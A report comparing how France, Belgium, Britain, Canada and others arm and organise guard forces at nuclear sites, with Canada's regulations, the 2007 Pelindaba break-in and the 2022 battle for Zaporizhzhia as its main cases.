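Seventeen of the 22 cases involved personal data. In three, the force lost equipment, devices or papers from its own secured premises, and in two, classified items were lost or stolen elsewhere. The force reported two data breaches to the national privacy regulator, after three years with none serious enough to report. One concerned employees' payslips, and the regulator closed it without further action. The other was still under investigation in July 2026.

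Payslips are a security concern because a list of armed officers and their personal details would help anyone hoping to bribe or threaten them.

ONR was more concerned with how the force manages computer security. After an inspection, it sent the CNC an enforcement letter with one formal issue and six supporting observations. According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, these were mainly about leadership, reporting and risk management, not faults in the technical defences. The force submitted an improvement plan by the 31 January 2026 deadline, but ONR asked for more detail and then paused the timetable so that the two could work on the plan together, although ONR will eventually have to judge it. The force is spending £300,000 on three specialists and also pays ONR for its advice.

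Misconduct is another concern in a force whose members have guns and access to nuclear sites. The CNC has expanded its anti-corruption unit and reports that it has removed "corrupt or unsuitable" officers after several long-delayed cases. Recent investigations have included false overtime or expense claims and misuse of official payment cards. A terrorist group might approach an officer with money problems and a record of dishonesty, although the conduct under investigation does not itself amount to helping an attacker. During the year, the CNC completed the last of the changes recommended in an earlier ONR review of its vetting.

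### The police reform of 2026

The government's Police Reform White Paper proposes fewer, larger police forces and a new National Police Force that would take over functions such as counter-terrorism. The new force could have absorbed the CNC, a small national force with a counter-terrorism role, but the initial review leaves the CNC out. Chesterman has been talking to the Home Office and the other specialist forces about what the reform might mean for them.

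For now the CNC keeps its separate employer, funding and legal duties, but the reform could change its work indirectly. If local forces merge, the CNC will have fewer partners to train with and fewer control rooms to call in an attack. A National Police Force in charge of counter-terrorism would also become the force most likely to request the CNC's surge officers, and might want a firmer claim on them than ten local forces have today.

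## Canada: armed guards employed by the operator

Canada's nuclear operators arm their own guards, which Canadian law allows but British law makes almost impossible for a power company. The operators' employees search vehicles and patrol the fence, and those in the response force carry guns. Five organisations hold the licences for Canada's 13 high-security sites, which include its large nuclear power stations.

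### From emergency orders to regulations

Canada did not require armed responders at its nuclear plants until after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), then issued two orders that required operators to strengthen their physical protection, including an on-site armed response force at power stations. A CNSC witness later told parliament that the standard came from an analysis of the design basis threat (transcript on openparliament.ca). Some operators introduced the measures gradually because they first had to build up an armed force. The utilities discussed their problems in a working group, and CNSC inspectors checked the results.

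The permanent rules took five years to complete: the government published a draft in June 2005 and approved the final text on 29 August 2006, and the rules came into force on 27 November. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Backgrounder on Amendments to the Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006) lists an armed force first among the new requirements. The force had to be available at all times and able to intervene immediately. The amendments also made operators responsible for some decisions about who could enter their sites, which the Commission had previously made.

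Operators could staff the force with their own security officers, or with police, soldiers or "any other force" under contract, as long as its members were trained with firearms and stationed permanently at the site.

### Police at Pickering and Darlington, a company team at Bruce

Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which the province owns, runs the Pickering and Darlington plants east of Toronto. It first hired the local police force, the Durham Regional Police Service, whose officers already had weapons, training and full legal powers.

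The contract lasted about ten years. *Outside the Fence* (Patten, 2015), an article for a Canadian police magazine, reports that OPG decided in 2008 to train its own officers, and that they had replaced the police by 2012. Paul Nadeau, OPG's vice-president for security, told Patten that many of the new officers had come from the police or the armed forces.

Patten doesn't give a reason for the change or the cost of either arrangement. Cost and control are the obvious possible reasons, but this is a guess. OPG was paying for officers with skills a power plant rarely needs, such as investigating burglaries, and they answered to a police chief who was also responsible for the rest of Durham.

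Bruce Power, a private company that runs eight reactors on Lake Huron, built its own response team instead of hiring police. Geography may partly explain the difference from Pickering and Darlington, which are close to a large suburban police force. The Bruce plant is in farming country, where a permanent police team would probably have had to come from elsewhere.

Both companies ended up employing their own responders, which suggests that the arrangement suits operators. Their choice is not evidence that OPG's employees would fight better than the Durham police they replaced.

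Ontario Power Generation's 2025 job advertisement, *Armed Nuclear Security Officer*, lists pay of 32.28 to 53.16 Canadian dollars an hour. Candidates need a diploma or degree in a subject such as criminology, and must pass a training course and fitness, medical and psychological tests. Two years of police, military or similar experience is an advantage but not a requirement.

The duties range from directing traffic and checking locks to carrying firearms in the response force. OPG also has unarmed officers who operate scanners and search equipment. In the IAEA's terms, some OPG employees are both guards and responders. Combining the roles saves money, but an armed officer who is searching a lorry at the gate may take longer to reach a vital area than one who is waiting for an alarm.

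Nadeau said that the officers had to pass a force-on-force exercise every year, and that OPG always had at least as many officers as the regulations required, and usually more. OPG does not disclose how many it has. Nadeau's statements are the company's own claims, although CNSC inspectors can check them.

### The regulations of 2025

On 30 October 2025, the government replaced the old rules with the *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025), which it published in the Canada Gazette in November with a long analysis of their costs and benefits. The new rules applied immediately to new facilities. Sites that already had a licence can follow the old rules until 30 October 2027, because operators persuaded the CNSC that the one year it first proposed was too short.

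The new text defines four terms that determine who may guard what:

- A **high-security site** is a nuclear facility that produces, processes, uses or stores Category I or II nuclear material.
- A **nuclear security officer** is a person whom the operator has authorized in writing to do that job.
- An **on-site nuclear response force** is either a team of nuclear security officers, or police or soldiers whose services the operator has retained. In both cases they must be permanently stationed at the site.
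- An **off-site response force** is a force stationed elsewhere. It can consist of police, soldiers, other people capable of stopping the expected attack, or a mixture.

The first definition no longer mentions power plants. Canada's existing reactors run on natural uranium, and fresh natural uranium is not in any of the three categories. But used fuel containing more than 500 grams of plutonium is Category II material, so a large power plant is still a high-security site.

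The main differences from the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2000), as amended in 2006 and later, are these:

| | Old regulations | New regulations |
|---|---|---|
| High-security sites | All commercial nuclear power plants, and sites with Category I or II material | Sites with Category I or II material |
| On-site force | Operator's officers, police, soldiers or "any other force" under contract | Operator's officers, police or soldiers |
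| Off-site force | Police | Police, soldiers or any other capable team |
| Outer barrier | Detailed designs, such as a 2.4-metre fence with barbed wire, or an equivalent | A barrier that, with other measures, gives responders enough time |
| Site threat assessment | A new one every 12 months | A new one every five years, with a yearly review |

The CNSC has moved towards what the IAEA calls a performance-based approach. An operator must have a "sufficient number" of nuclear security officers at all times to patrol, search people and vehicles, detain intruders and help to stop an attack. The regulations do not set a number. The operator proposes a minimum in its licence application, with an analysis of the routes attackers might take, the delay at each barrier and the time responders need. The CNSC can then check whether responders could stop attackers in time.

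Before authorizing an officer, the operator must test the person's knowledge of the site and obtain certificates from a doctor, a fitness specialist and a psychologist. Officers must be Canadian citizens or permanent residents and hold an enhanced security clearance, which requires a criminal record check, five years of personal history, an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and a credit check. The credit check is new and is meant to find people whose debts might make them easy to bribe. The operator grants both the authorization and the clearance, for up to five years at a time.

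Members of the on-site force must be authorized to carry firearms in Canada and qualified to use them. The operator must supply the weapons and equipment needed to meet the design basis threat, but the regulations do not list specific items.

Each site must hold a security drill at least every 30 days, and every officer with a role in the contingency plan must take part at least once a quarter. Each site must also hold a full exercise with the off-site force every two years. The IAEA recommends exercises at least once a year for sites with Category I material. Canada's full exercises alone don't meet that recommendation, although the monthly drills may make up the difference.

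The operator gives the CNSC four months' notice of the full exercise, so the defenders probably know it is coming. The operator evaluates its own officers' performance and sends the record to the CNSC within 180 days. CNSC staff also assess exercises, so the test is more independent than it appears from the written procedure.

Arrangements with the off-site force must be in writing and cover how the operator calls for help, who does what, and how the two forces will work together. Members of the off-site force must visit the plant every year, and in an emergency they can enter without the usual clearance.

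### Plants without an armed force on site

The most important change is an exception that lets an operator do without an on-site response force if its other measures would still stop the attackers in the design basis threat. At least 90 days before the site starts operating without the force, the operator has to explain to the CNSC how those measures would stop them. The exception covers both existing and new plants.

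The operator must notify the CNSC but does not need its approval. The CNSC can still challenge the explanation and penalise an operator that falls short. Parliament amended Canada's main nuclear law in 2023 to require approval, but the amendments were still not in force in May 2026.

The exception matters most for small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts, roughly a third as much as a large reactor. Under the same rules, a small reactor needs nearly as many guards as a much larger plant. According to the Canada Gazette, each member of the response force costs about 143,000 Canadian dollars a year, including overheads, so a post staffed by five people costs 715,000 dollars a year. Industry representatives told the CNSC that a small reactor with security built into its design, and with help from outside responders, could manage with five fewer posts, which would save about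 3.6 million dollars a year.

This saving makes up 197 million of the 222 million dollars of benefits priced in the official analysis of the new regulations, which puts their costs at 141 million. The analysis assumes that Canada will have about 30 small reactors by 2036, but by April 2025 the CNSC had licensed the construction of one. If the country builds few or none, the regulations have a net cost of 101 million dollars. These figures exclude any reduction in the risk of an attack, which the CNSC reasonably considered too uncertain to price.

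A reactor buried underground behind heavy doors might delay attackers long enough for police to arrive, but the operator can't be sure they will come. The regulations require an operator without its own force to arrange for enough trained and equipped outside responders, but they put no duty on the police. If the local tactical team is dealing with a hostage-taking fifty kilometres away, nobody will come to the plant, even though the operator has a signed agreement. The Belgian government moved police away from Doel because it needed them at the port of Antwerp, so an operator has reason to worry even when a force has promised to help.

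### Why an employee may carry a gun

A Canadian police officer carries a gun as part of the office. A power company's employee has to rely on a patchwork of laws.

The first is federal firearms law. In its advertisement, OPG asks for a restricted firearms licence, which a target shooter also needs to possess a handgun. A civilian who carries a handgun for work also needs a separate authorization. Police forces and other public agencies hold weapons under different rules, which do not cover nuclear operators.

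This makes it awkward to equip a response force, because ordinary companies cannot freely buy some police equipment, such as high-capacity magazines. Between May and July 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) consulted the public on rules that would, among other things, transfer ownership of firearms to operators, according to its *What We Hear Report for DIS-24-04* (2025). The proposal implies that someone else, possibly the CNSC itself, owns at least some of the weapons that company officers now carry.

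The second question is whether the employee is a "peace officer", a legal status that police have and that legislatures can give to others. According to OPG's advertisement, its officers act as peace officers under Ontario's Public Works Protection Act. Ontario repealed that 1939 law in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower one for courts, power stations and nuclear sites, so the advertisement probably repeats wording that was ten years out of date. A provincial law also cannot give officers at plants in different provinces a single national status.

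The Criminal Code sets the limits on force. Anyone legally authorized to enforce the law may use as much force as necessary, if they act on reasonable grounds. They may use force likely to kill only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to save themselves, or someone under their protection, from death or serious injury. As in Britain, an intruder's presence inside the fence does not by itself justify lethal force. An officer who shot someone about to blow up a cooling pump could argue that the resulting radioactive release would have endangered everyone at the plant, but would have to show afterwards that this belief was reasonable.

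Police officers have wider powers than private citizens to arrest suspects and to use force against those who flee, and both powers matter at a nuclear site. Private citizens can generally arrest only people they find committing a crime or fleeing from one while being pursued. Police can also arrest someone they reasonably believe has committed a serious crime or is about to. The Criminal Code also lets peace officers use lethal force, under strict conditions, against a dangerous suspect who runs away, which could matter if a thief were leaving with plutonium.

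The 2023 amendments would reduce this gap, but the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997) lists them as not yet in force. Parliament passed them as part of a larger law on firearms. They would let the CNSC designate a company's security officers as peace officers for a particular site. The officers could check identities, search people, seize dangerous objects and arrest someone they reasonably believed was about to commit a crime there. The Code's rule on fleeing suspects would also apply to them, but only at their own site. They would have to hand over anyone they arrested to the police as soon as they could.

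The amendments would also let the CNSC authorize operators to acquire otherwise prohibited weapons. They would make company employees the normal choice for a response force, and an operator that preferred police or soldiers would need the CNSC's approval.

A CNSC witness told parliament that the changes would bring "better clarity" to an existing scheme (transcript on openparliament.ca). The changes are more important than that suggests, because an employee's right to arrest someone before an attack, or to shoot at an escaping thief, should not depend on how a court reads several provincial and federal laws together. The delay is hard to justify, since these officers have been carrying guns for years. The 2025 regulations could have included the detailed rules but do not.

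### Whether operators should employ the force

Company guards have a clear advantage in knowing the site. They patrol the same buildings for years, work with control room staff, and learn which doors stick and which corridors are dead ends. Belgian soldiers have less chance to learn this because they rotate through the job. The advantage comes more from staying at one plant than from having a particular employer, so a police team that stays, as the French platoons do, can learn the site too.

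An operator has more control over whether guards stay at its plant when it employs them itself. A police chief cannot send OPG's officers to a riot in Toronto, and a minister cannot replace them with soldiers to fill a gap elsewhere. OPG also changed forces more smoothly than Belgium because it trained its own officers over four years while it still had a police contract. However, a company's guards may be able to strike, whereas Ontario's police are not allowed to. Federal labour law requires employers and unions to maintain services that prevent an immediate and serious danger to the public. This should keep armed officers at their posts during a strike, but a plant could still be short of other staff.

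The company also has a single chain of command for the first minutes of an attack. The alarm station staff, guards and response force all work for it, so nobody has to establish who is in charge before acting. In France, by contrast, the prefect takes over from the plant director. In Canada the handover comes later in a serious attack, when the police arrive and have to work with the company's officers. OPG tested this kind of cooperation in May 2014, when 50 agencies took part in its first large emergency exercise in 15 years. The exercise simulated a nuclear accident rather than an armed attack. Patten reports that Nadeau thought the agencies needed to get better at confirming information with each other, and said they could not wait another 15 years to repeat the exercise.

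Critics of company guards worry most that operators will cut guards to save money. An operator that cuts one post saves 715,000 dollars a year and will probably never find out whether it needed the post, since attacks are so rare. The new regulations increase the temptation by letting operators work out how many guards they need, though the CNSC can inspect the site and fine an operator that has too few officers. Operators that use police also have a reason to cut, because EDF and the British operators pay for their forces too. A regulator that can refuse a bad plan protects plants from unsafe cuts, and the CNSC will need enough specialists to judge each plan now that it cannot count guards against a fixed number.

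Public accountability is a more serious weakness. An independent provincial agency investigates when a police officer in Ontario shoots someone, but it has no general role when a company guard does, so ordinary police would handle the case. The 2023 amendments would require the CNSC to ensure there is a process for complaints about officers' use of their peace officer powers. That would help, but the CNSC is a nuclear regulator with little experience of judging whether an arrest was lawful or a search was humiliating.

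The public also had little influence on the rules. Of the 107 comments on the 2022 draft regulations, 103 came from industry and four from the public, who would live with the consequences of a successful attack. Operators had good reasons for some of their objections, such as the cost of a second fence at sites with no room for one.

Limiting company guards' powers beyond the fence keeps them from becoming a private police force, but it also restricts what they can do about threats there. A British nuclear officer can question someone photographing the defences from a public road, while a Canadian company officer could do little more than watch and call the police, even under the 2023 amendments. This division of work is reasonable for a stranger with a camera, but less satisfactory for one launching a drone, which could be over the reactor before a patrol car arrived.

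## Two armed attacks on guarded sites: Pelindaba in 2007 and Zaporizhzhia in 2022

Most of the evidence on how well the French, Belgian, British and Canadian forces would fight comes from exercises, but guards at two sites elsewhere have faced real armed attacks. In 2007 a few intruders broke into Pelindaba, a South African research centre that held uranium suitable for bombs, shot an employee and escaped. In 2022 the Russian army captured Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian power plant, which it still holds.

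### The night at Pelindaba

The state-owned Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa (Necsa) runs Pelindaba, which is half an hour's drive west of Pretoria. The apartheid government secretly built six nuclear bombs, and after it dismantled them, their highly enriched uranium went into a vault at Pelindaba. The Center for Public Integrity put the amount at about 220 kilograms, dozens of times the IAEA's Category I threshold.

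Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men came through the perimeter fence. A camera recorded them, but the guards who should have been watching the screens reported nothing, according to CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?* (2008). The men then walked about 1.2 kilometres uphill to the emergency control centre, where staff monitor alarms.

Two people were inside. Ria Meiring was standing in for a colleague who had gone to a party. Her fiancé, Anton Gerber, who had worked at Pelindaba for 30 years, was keeping her company. Gerber told CBS that he saw the gunmen through a crack in the door and telephoned the security office, about three minutes away. One man put a gun to Meiring's head while the others attacked Gerber with an iron bar. He fought back, and one of them shot him in the chest, but he survived. The intruders then fled, leaving behind a computer they had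 tried to take.

According to a phone log that the CBS journalists saw, security arrived 24 minutes after his call. Rob Adam, Necsa's chief executive, told them it had taken "a couple of minutes" but could not give an exact figure.

A second group had breached the fence about 1.6 kilometres away at around the same time. A patrol exchanged fire with the group and drove it off, according to Sowetan's *NO THREAT TO reactor* (2008). The Center for Public Integrity, whose sources knew the contents of a confidential investigation, reported that security forces never directly confronted the raiders. The gunfight is more likely, because Necsa itself reported that November that shots had been fired on another part of the site. CBS News' *S. Africa Mum Over Nuclear Site Break-In* relayed an early newspaper account that guards had attacked the first group too, but the phone log makes that hard to believe.

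| Step | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A camera recorded the men | A patrol probably met them |
| Assessment | Failed: nobody reported the pictures | The patrol could see them |
| Interruption | Failed: help took 24 minutes, by the phone log | Probably succeeded |
| Neutralization | Not tested | The intruders gave up, but nobody caught them |

The failure to assess the pictures was the most serious. One of the men spent about 20 minutes at the fence, and the walk uphill took perhaps another 15. If a guard had raised the alarm at the start, the response force would have had around 35 minutes to reach the control centre before the intruders did, so even a 24-minute response would have been in time. Instead, Gerber gave the first warning when the men were already in the building.

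### Burglars or uranium thieves

Five days after the break-in, Adam's first impression was that the two groups "must have been co-ordinated", though he had no evidence yet (AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007)). A year later he told CBS the break-in was "random criminality" by one technically sophisticated man and some friends. Ronnie Kasrils, the intelligence minister at the time, also thought it looked like a routine burglary.

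South Africa invited an IAEA team, which visited in January 2008. The IAEA (2008) announced that there was no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under threat at any time. Under the agency's rules, the South African government had to approve that statement. It may still be accurate, since nobody reported the intruders anywhere near the vault, but it does not explain why help was so slow.

Adam had hired a former employee of Kroll, an international investigations firm, to investigate the raid, and the confidential 98-page report was finished in March 2009. According to people who knew its contents, it concluded that the raiders had special training and inside help, had planned carefully, and were probably after the uranium. William Tobey, a senior American nuclear security official at the time of the raid, was also convinced that an insider took part, but was unsure what the raiders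 wanted. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the burglary theory "utterly nonsensical", arguing that nobody would break through a fence like Pelindaba's to steal a mobile phone.

There is strong evidence that the raiders knew the site. Necsa acknowledged that the four men had prior knowledge of its security measures, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*. This knowledge could have come from a current or former employee or a contractor.

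The evidence that they wanted the uranium is weaker. They may have gone to the control centre to stop staff from calling for help while they or the second group went on to the vault, but they left before their purpose became clear. More fences, cameras and locks stood between them and the uranium. Adam argued that sophisticated terrorists would have killed Gerber, but this proves little because professional thieves might well leave once they knew that someone had telephoned for help.

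The police did little to settle the question. Gerber said investigators took ten months to interview him. The private investigator identified two suspects, but the police never questioned them, according to the Center for Public Integrity's sources. More than seven years after the raid, nobody had been charged. Bismark Tyobeka, then head of South Africa's nuclear regulator, said this left everybody worried, but he did not think it was his job to press the police.

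### What Necsa changed

Necsa fired the two camera operators and suspended a group of security staff, including their manager. It had begun a programme of security improvements in 2006, the year before the raid. The IAEA's experts called the programme an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site and proposed further training and equipment.

South Africa at first refused an American offer of help. In 2009 Necsa's security manager told American officials that he needed more sensors, cameras, fencing and training, but other officials worried that the money would come out of nuclear research. The government agreed only after the United States offered 8 million dollars and threatened to withhold fuel for Pelindaba's research reactor. Necsa spent another 1.4 million on a new perimeter fence and a stronger emergency centre.

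In 2007 the camera worked but nobody acted on the picture, so better equipment would not have helped much. Lapses continued after the raid. In a press release carried in allAfrica's *Nuclear Security Breach*, an opposition politician complained that Necsa had taken more than a month to tell the regulator about another breach, in April 2012. When a journalist from the Center for Public Integrity visited in 2014, the fingerprint scanners at the entrance were out of order on two days, and guards waved him through.

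President Obama wrote twice to President Zuma, asking him to convert the uranium into a form unusable in a bomb. That would have removed the reason to steal it, but Zuma did not agree. Abdul Minty, a senior South African diplomat, had asked CBS why his country should give up its uranium when others kept theirs.

### The battle for Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia, on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear power plant, with six reactors. Ukraine's National Guard protected it. Like the French gendarmerie, the National Guard is a military force with police duties.

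The guards at Zaporizhzhia had some warning. In a letter dated 1 March 2022, Russia told the IAEA that its troops controlled the territory around the plant, according to the IAEA's *Update 6* (2022). Two days later the plant said on its website that its military unit was ready for combat.

That night somebody streamed footage from the plant's security cameras on YouTube. NPR's *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster* (2022) reconstructs the battle from more than four hours of it.

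| Time, 3–4 March 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| Just before 11.30 p.m. | The stream begins; two tanks and about ten armoured vehicles then approach slowly |
| About 12.50 a.m. | A Ukrainian missile disables one of the tanks, and the Russians return fire |
| Until about 2.25 a.m. | The Russians advance to the front gate, firing mostly at a training centre and the main offices |
| About 2.50 a.m. | Fire engines arrive, and Russian troops apparently turn them back while the training centre burns |

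Three Ukrainian servicemen died and two were wounded, according to the plant's operator, Energoatom (Interfax-Ukraine, *Three Ukrainian servicemen killed, two wounded in night attack on Zaporizhia NPP*, 2022). No plant employees were hurt. The Russian National Guard later claimed that about 240 Ukrainians had laid down their arms after talks and gone home (Interfax, *Ukrainian servicemen guarding Zaporizhzhya NPP lay down their arms, let go home*, 2022). If that figure is right, the garrison was nearly five times the size of an average French platoon.

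Russia's Defence Ministry claimed instead that Ukrainian saboteurs had fired on a Russian patrol from the training centre (Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry reports Ukrainian saboteurs' attack on Zaporizhzhya NPP patrol* (2022)). The video shows a column led by tanks advancing on the plant, which does not look like a normal patrol. Leone Hadavi, an analyst who helped NPR with the footage, concluded that the Russians had planned the attack.

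The first reports understated the damage. The IAEA's *Update 11* (2022), published that morning and based on information from Ukraine, mentioned one projectile, a fire in the training building and no damage to safety systems. In fact, several shots hit the training building. The fighting also damaged the reactor 1 building, the reactor 6 transformer and two of the four high-voltage lines. Two shells landed in the spent fuel area, and what appeared to be another ended up on a walkway less than 80 metres from reactor 2. No radioactive material escaped.

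Thick steel and concrete protected the reactors, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that much of their safety equipment has no such protection. Backup generators are in fairly ordinary buildings, and cooling pipes run outdoors. If the fighting had destroyed enough of this equipment and engineers had been unable to reach the backups, he thought the fuel could have started to melt within a couple of hours.

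The guards at Zaporizhzhia detected the attackers, recognised them and met them before they reached the reactors, but could not stop them because the attackers were an army.

### Who has controlled the plant since

Russia has controlled security at Zaporizhzhia since the morning of 4 March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors, but within days the plant's managers were taking orders from the Russian commander. Ukraine told the IAEA that even technical measures needed his prior approval (IAEA, *Update 13*, 2022). This reversed the arrangement at French plants, where the director has authority over the gendarmes' daily work.

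On 9 March the Russian National Guard announced that it had full control of the site. Russia still controlled the site's management in December 2026, according to AFP's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

All six reactors are in cold shutdown, but the pumps that cool their fuel still need electricity. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining power line, reportedly because of military activity. It then depended on emergency diesel generators for the 28th time since the invasion, and operators turned off the heating and two of the four running generators to save fuel (World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026)). On 1 December the plant reported its first delivery of diesel since March.

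The IAEA then arranged a local ceasefire, the ninth of the war, so engineers could repair the line across the river. It took effect on 5 December, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), and the plant had outside power again that evening.

Staff have been in danger too. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called for an immediate end to attacks on them (Vedomosti's *Гросси* (2026)). Armed guards can do little about any of this, because they cannot protect a power line many kilometres away or stop shells from landing on the site.

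### Attacks beyond the design basis threat

A plant's design basis threat does not include an invading army, because defeating armies is the job of the state's armed forces. American regulations explicitly exempt the operator of a nuclear plant from protecting it against attacks by an enemy of the United States.

Four armed men with inside knowledge should be within the design basis threat of any site that holds uranium for bombs, so the break-in is evidence that Pelindaba's protection was poor. We can infer little from the defeat at Zaporizhzhia about whether the National Guard unit was good at its job, since the unit might have beaten four intruders easily.

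Ukraine could have stationed more soldiers at the plant, with tanks and artillery, but Russia could then have sent more forces too, and the two sides would have fought a larger battle at the site. More guards help against a small group because it cannot easily call for reinforcements as an army can.

Some attacks beyond the design basis threat involve no soldiers at the site. Grossi told the agency's board that on 17 May 2026 a drone with a large explosive charge damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. He said the plant then needed diesel power (IAEA (2026)). Even an operator that prepares for drones would struggle to defend a plant against a hostile state's full arsenal.

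In March 2026 the British government told the board that Ukraine's plants faced a level of risk "far beyond anything foreseen in their original design" (*Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine*, 2026).

### What the law of war protects

International law is supposed to restrain an army that guards cannot stop. The main rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties.

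Article 56 forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release radioactivity and cause severe losses among civilians. It gives the same protection to other military objectives at or near the station. An army that wants to destroy a guard post beside a reactor therefore has to consider whether its shells might cause such a release.

A power station loses this special protection only if it provides electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. As of late 2026, Zaporizhzhia cannot meet this condition because none of its reactors is producing electricity.

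Under the article, warring parties should also try to avoid placing military objectives near a plant, but they may build installations whose sole purpose is to defend it. The enemy may not attack these installations, provided that the defenders fight only to repel attacks on the plant and have only the weapons they need for that. The text mentions only installations, but it presumably also protects the guards inside them, since shelling a guard post would also harm its occupants. Soldiers who use the plant as a base for firing at enemy positions elsewhere lose this protection.

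Article 56 covers power stations but not research centres such as Pelindaba. It restricts attacks on a plant but does not forbid capturing one, so troops who walked in without firing would not break it. The United States has never ratified the protocol, and Britain and France declared when they joined that they could not guarantee absolute protection to plants that help an enemy's war effort, or to the people defending them.

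The Russian troops who attacked Zaporizhzhia on 4 March would have difficulty defending their conduct under Article 56, even if they argued that they were shooting at armed guards rather than reactors. The article also covers targets near a plant, and the troops' fire reached a reactor building and the spent fuel area.

The guards' employer also affects their legal position in a war. Soldiers, including French gendarmes, may lawfully fight an invader and become prisoners of war if captured. Police officers and company guards are normally civilians. They may defend themselves against unlawful violence, but if they join the fighting, the enemy may lawfully shoot at them and later prosecute them for taking part. A government that relies on police, as Britain does, or on company guards, as Canada does, therefore needs to decide in advance what they should do if an army arrives.

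### Whether soldiers draw fire

One argument against posting soldiers at a plant is that they make it a target. The battle at Zaporizhzhia gives this some support. The Russians advanced slowly for more than an hour, and the heavy firing began only after a Ukrainian missile hit one of their tanks. If the guards had surrendered at once, fewer shells would probably have landed near the reactors.

Russian forces took the closed Chernobyl plant on 24 February 2022 without a battle like the one at Zaporizhzhia, and held it for five weeks. Both plants were captured, but only Zaporizhzhia, where the guards resisted, suffered this kind of damage during its capture. The comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl no longer had working reactors and was on the Russian route to Kyiv.

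The occupation also supports the argument. In September 2022 the IAEA called for vehicles to be removed from places where they could interfere with safety equipment, according to The Insider. It also proposed a protection zone around the plant, without blaming either side for the shelling (World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for nuclear safety exclusion zone around Zaporizhzhia*). But these troops and vehicles belonged to an occupying army on a front line, and a small guard force with rifles is a much less attractive target.

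The opposing argument is that an undefended plant invites seizure. The evidence that guards deter an army is poor. The Russians knew that Zaporizhzhia had a garrison and came anyway, with enough vehicles to defeat it. But a war also brings saboteurs, deserters and small raiding parties. A dozen people could seize an unguarded plant, and even a modest guard force could stop many such groups.

The two arguments are partly about different attackers, so a government can accept some of each. It can keep a lightly armed force at the plant against small groups, and try to stop an army much further away. In March 2022, for example, Russian troops were advancing towards the South Ukraine plant when Ukrainian forces stopped them around the town of Voznesensk, roughly 30 kilometres from the reactors, and Russia never captured the plant.

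The harder decision is what the guards should do if the army fails to stop the enemy. Fighting for an hour could give engineers time to shut down the reactors and prepare the backup generators, but it could also destroy the equipment they need. A standing order to surrender to any army would reduce that danger. If the enemy learned of it, though, capturing the plant would become easier and more tempting. Governments therefore have a good reason to keep such orders secret, but the guards need to know them before an attack.

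### Why two attacks do not give a success rate

At Pelindaba, armed intruders reached a control centre even though the site had cameras, a patrol and a security office three minutes away. At Zaporizhzhia, a large garrison lost the plant in a few hours despite having warning of an attack. These cases show that such failures are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often they would happen.

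The two attacks are hard to classify as successes or failures of security. The raiders took no uranium from Pelindaba, so security succeeded that night if uranium was their aim. But an employee who happened to be there disrupted the first group, and a security manager could hardly credit the response force for that.

These two attacks are too few and too different to show how often armed guards succeed. If Pelindaba counts as a success for the guards and Zaporizhzhia as a failure, and both were random draws from the same kind of attack, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1 to 99 per cent. They were not random draws, and the four burglars or terrorists at Pelindaba had little in common with the tank column at Zaporizhzhia.

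The public also hears mainly about attacks that take place. A group that watches a plant, sees armed gendarmes and goes home leaves no record, although deterring such groups is part of the gendarmes' job. Governments may keep failed attempts secret.

Adding older attacks would not solve the problem. In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson planted four bombs at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, where he worked. allAfrica's press release describes the attack as one of the most successful ever recorded on a nuclear installation. Counting Koeberg would lower the guards' success rate to one in three, but Wilkinson never had to fight his way past a guard.

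## How the national arrangements compare

Real attacks are too rare to show which kind of force works best, but we can compare how governments organise, pay for and test their forces. The table describes power plants as of December 2026.

| | France | Belgium | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Gendarmerie | Armed forces, since July 2025 | Civil Nuclear Police Authority | Operator, which may hire police or soldiers instead |
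| **Command** | Plant director day to day; prefect and gendarmerie in an attack | Army, under Federal Police direction | CNC; local police if the incident spreads | Operator, until police arrive |
| **Who pays** | EDF | Electrabel in 2016; unclear since 2025 | Operators | Operators |
| **Source of power to use force** | Gendarmes' police powers | Police authority; no separate law for soldiers yet | General criminal law and constables' powers | Firearms licences and the Criminal Code |
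| **On site?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless other measures would stop the attackers |
| **Tests** | Exercises run by the GIGN and the energy ministry | No published results | Yearly exercises watched by ONR | Monthly drills; full exercise every two years |
| **Known weakness** | Few gendarmes on duty at some hours | Frequent changes of force | A national emergency could draw officers away | Guards have weaker powers than police |

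### Spain and Germany

Spain adopted a model close to France's. A royal decree of December 2015 provided for response units of the Guardia Civil, a national police force with military status, inside nuclear power plants. The operators pay for the units through a special charge. Spanish law also lets private guards carry guns at power stations. Unlike at a French plant, an attacker might therefore meet an armed company guard before meeting the police.

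Germany relies on police based off site to defeat attackers. It closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but it still has to protect spent fuel in storage halls beside many of the old plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the operator and the state coordinate their measures. The operator provides barriers and guards to delay attackers until the police arrive.

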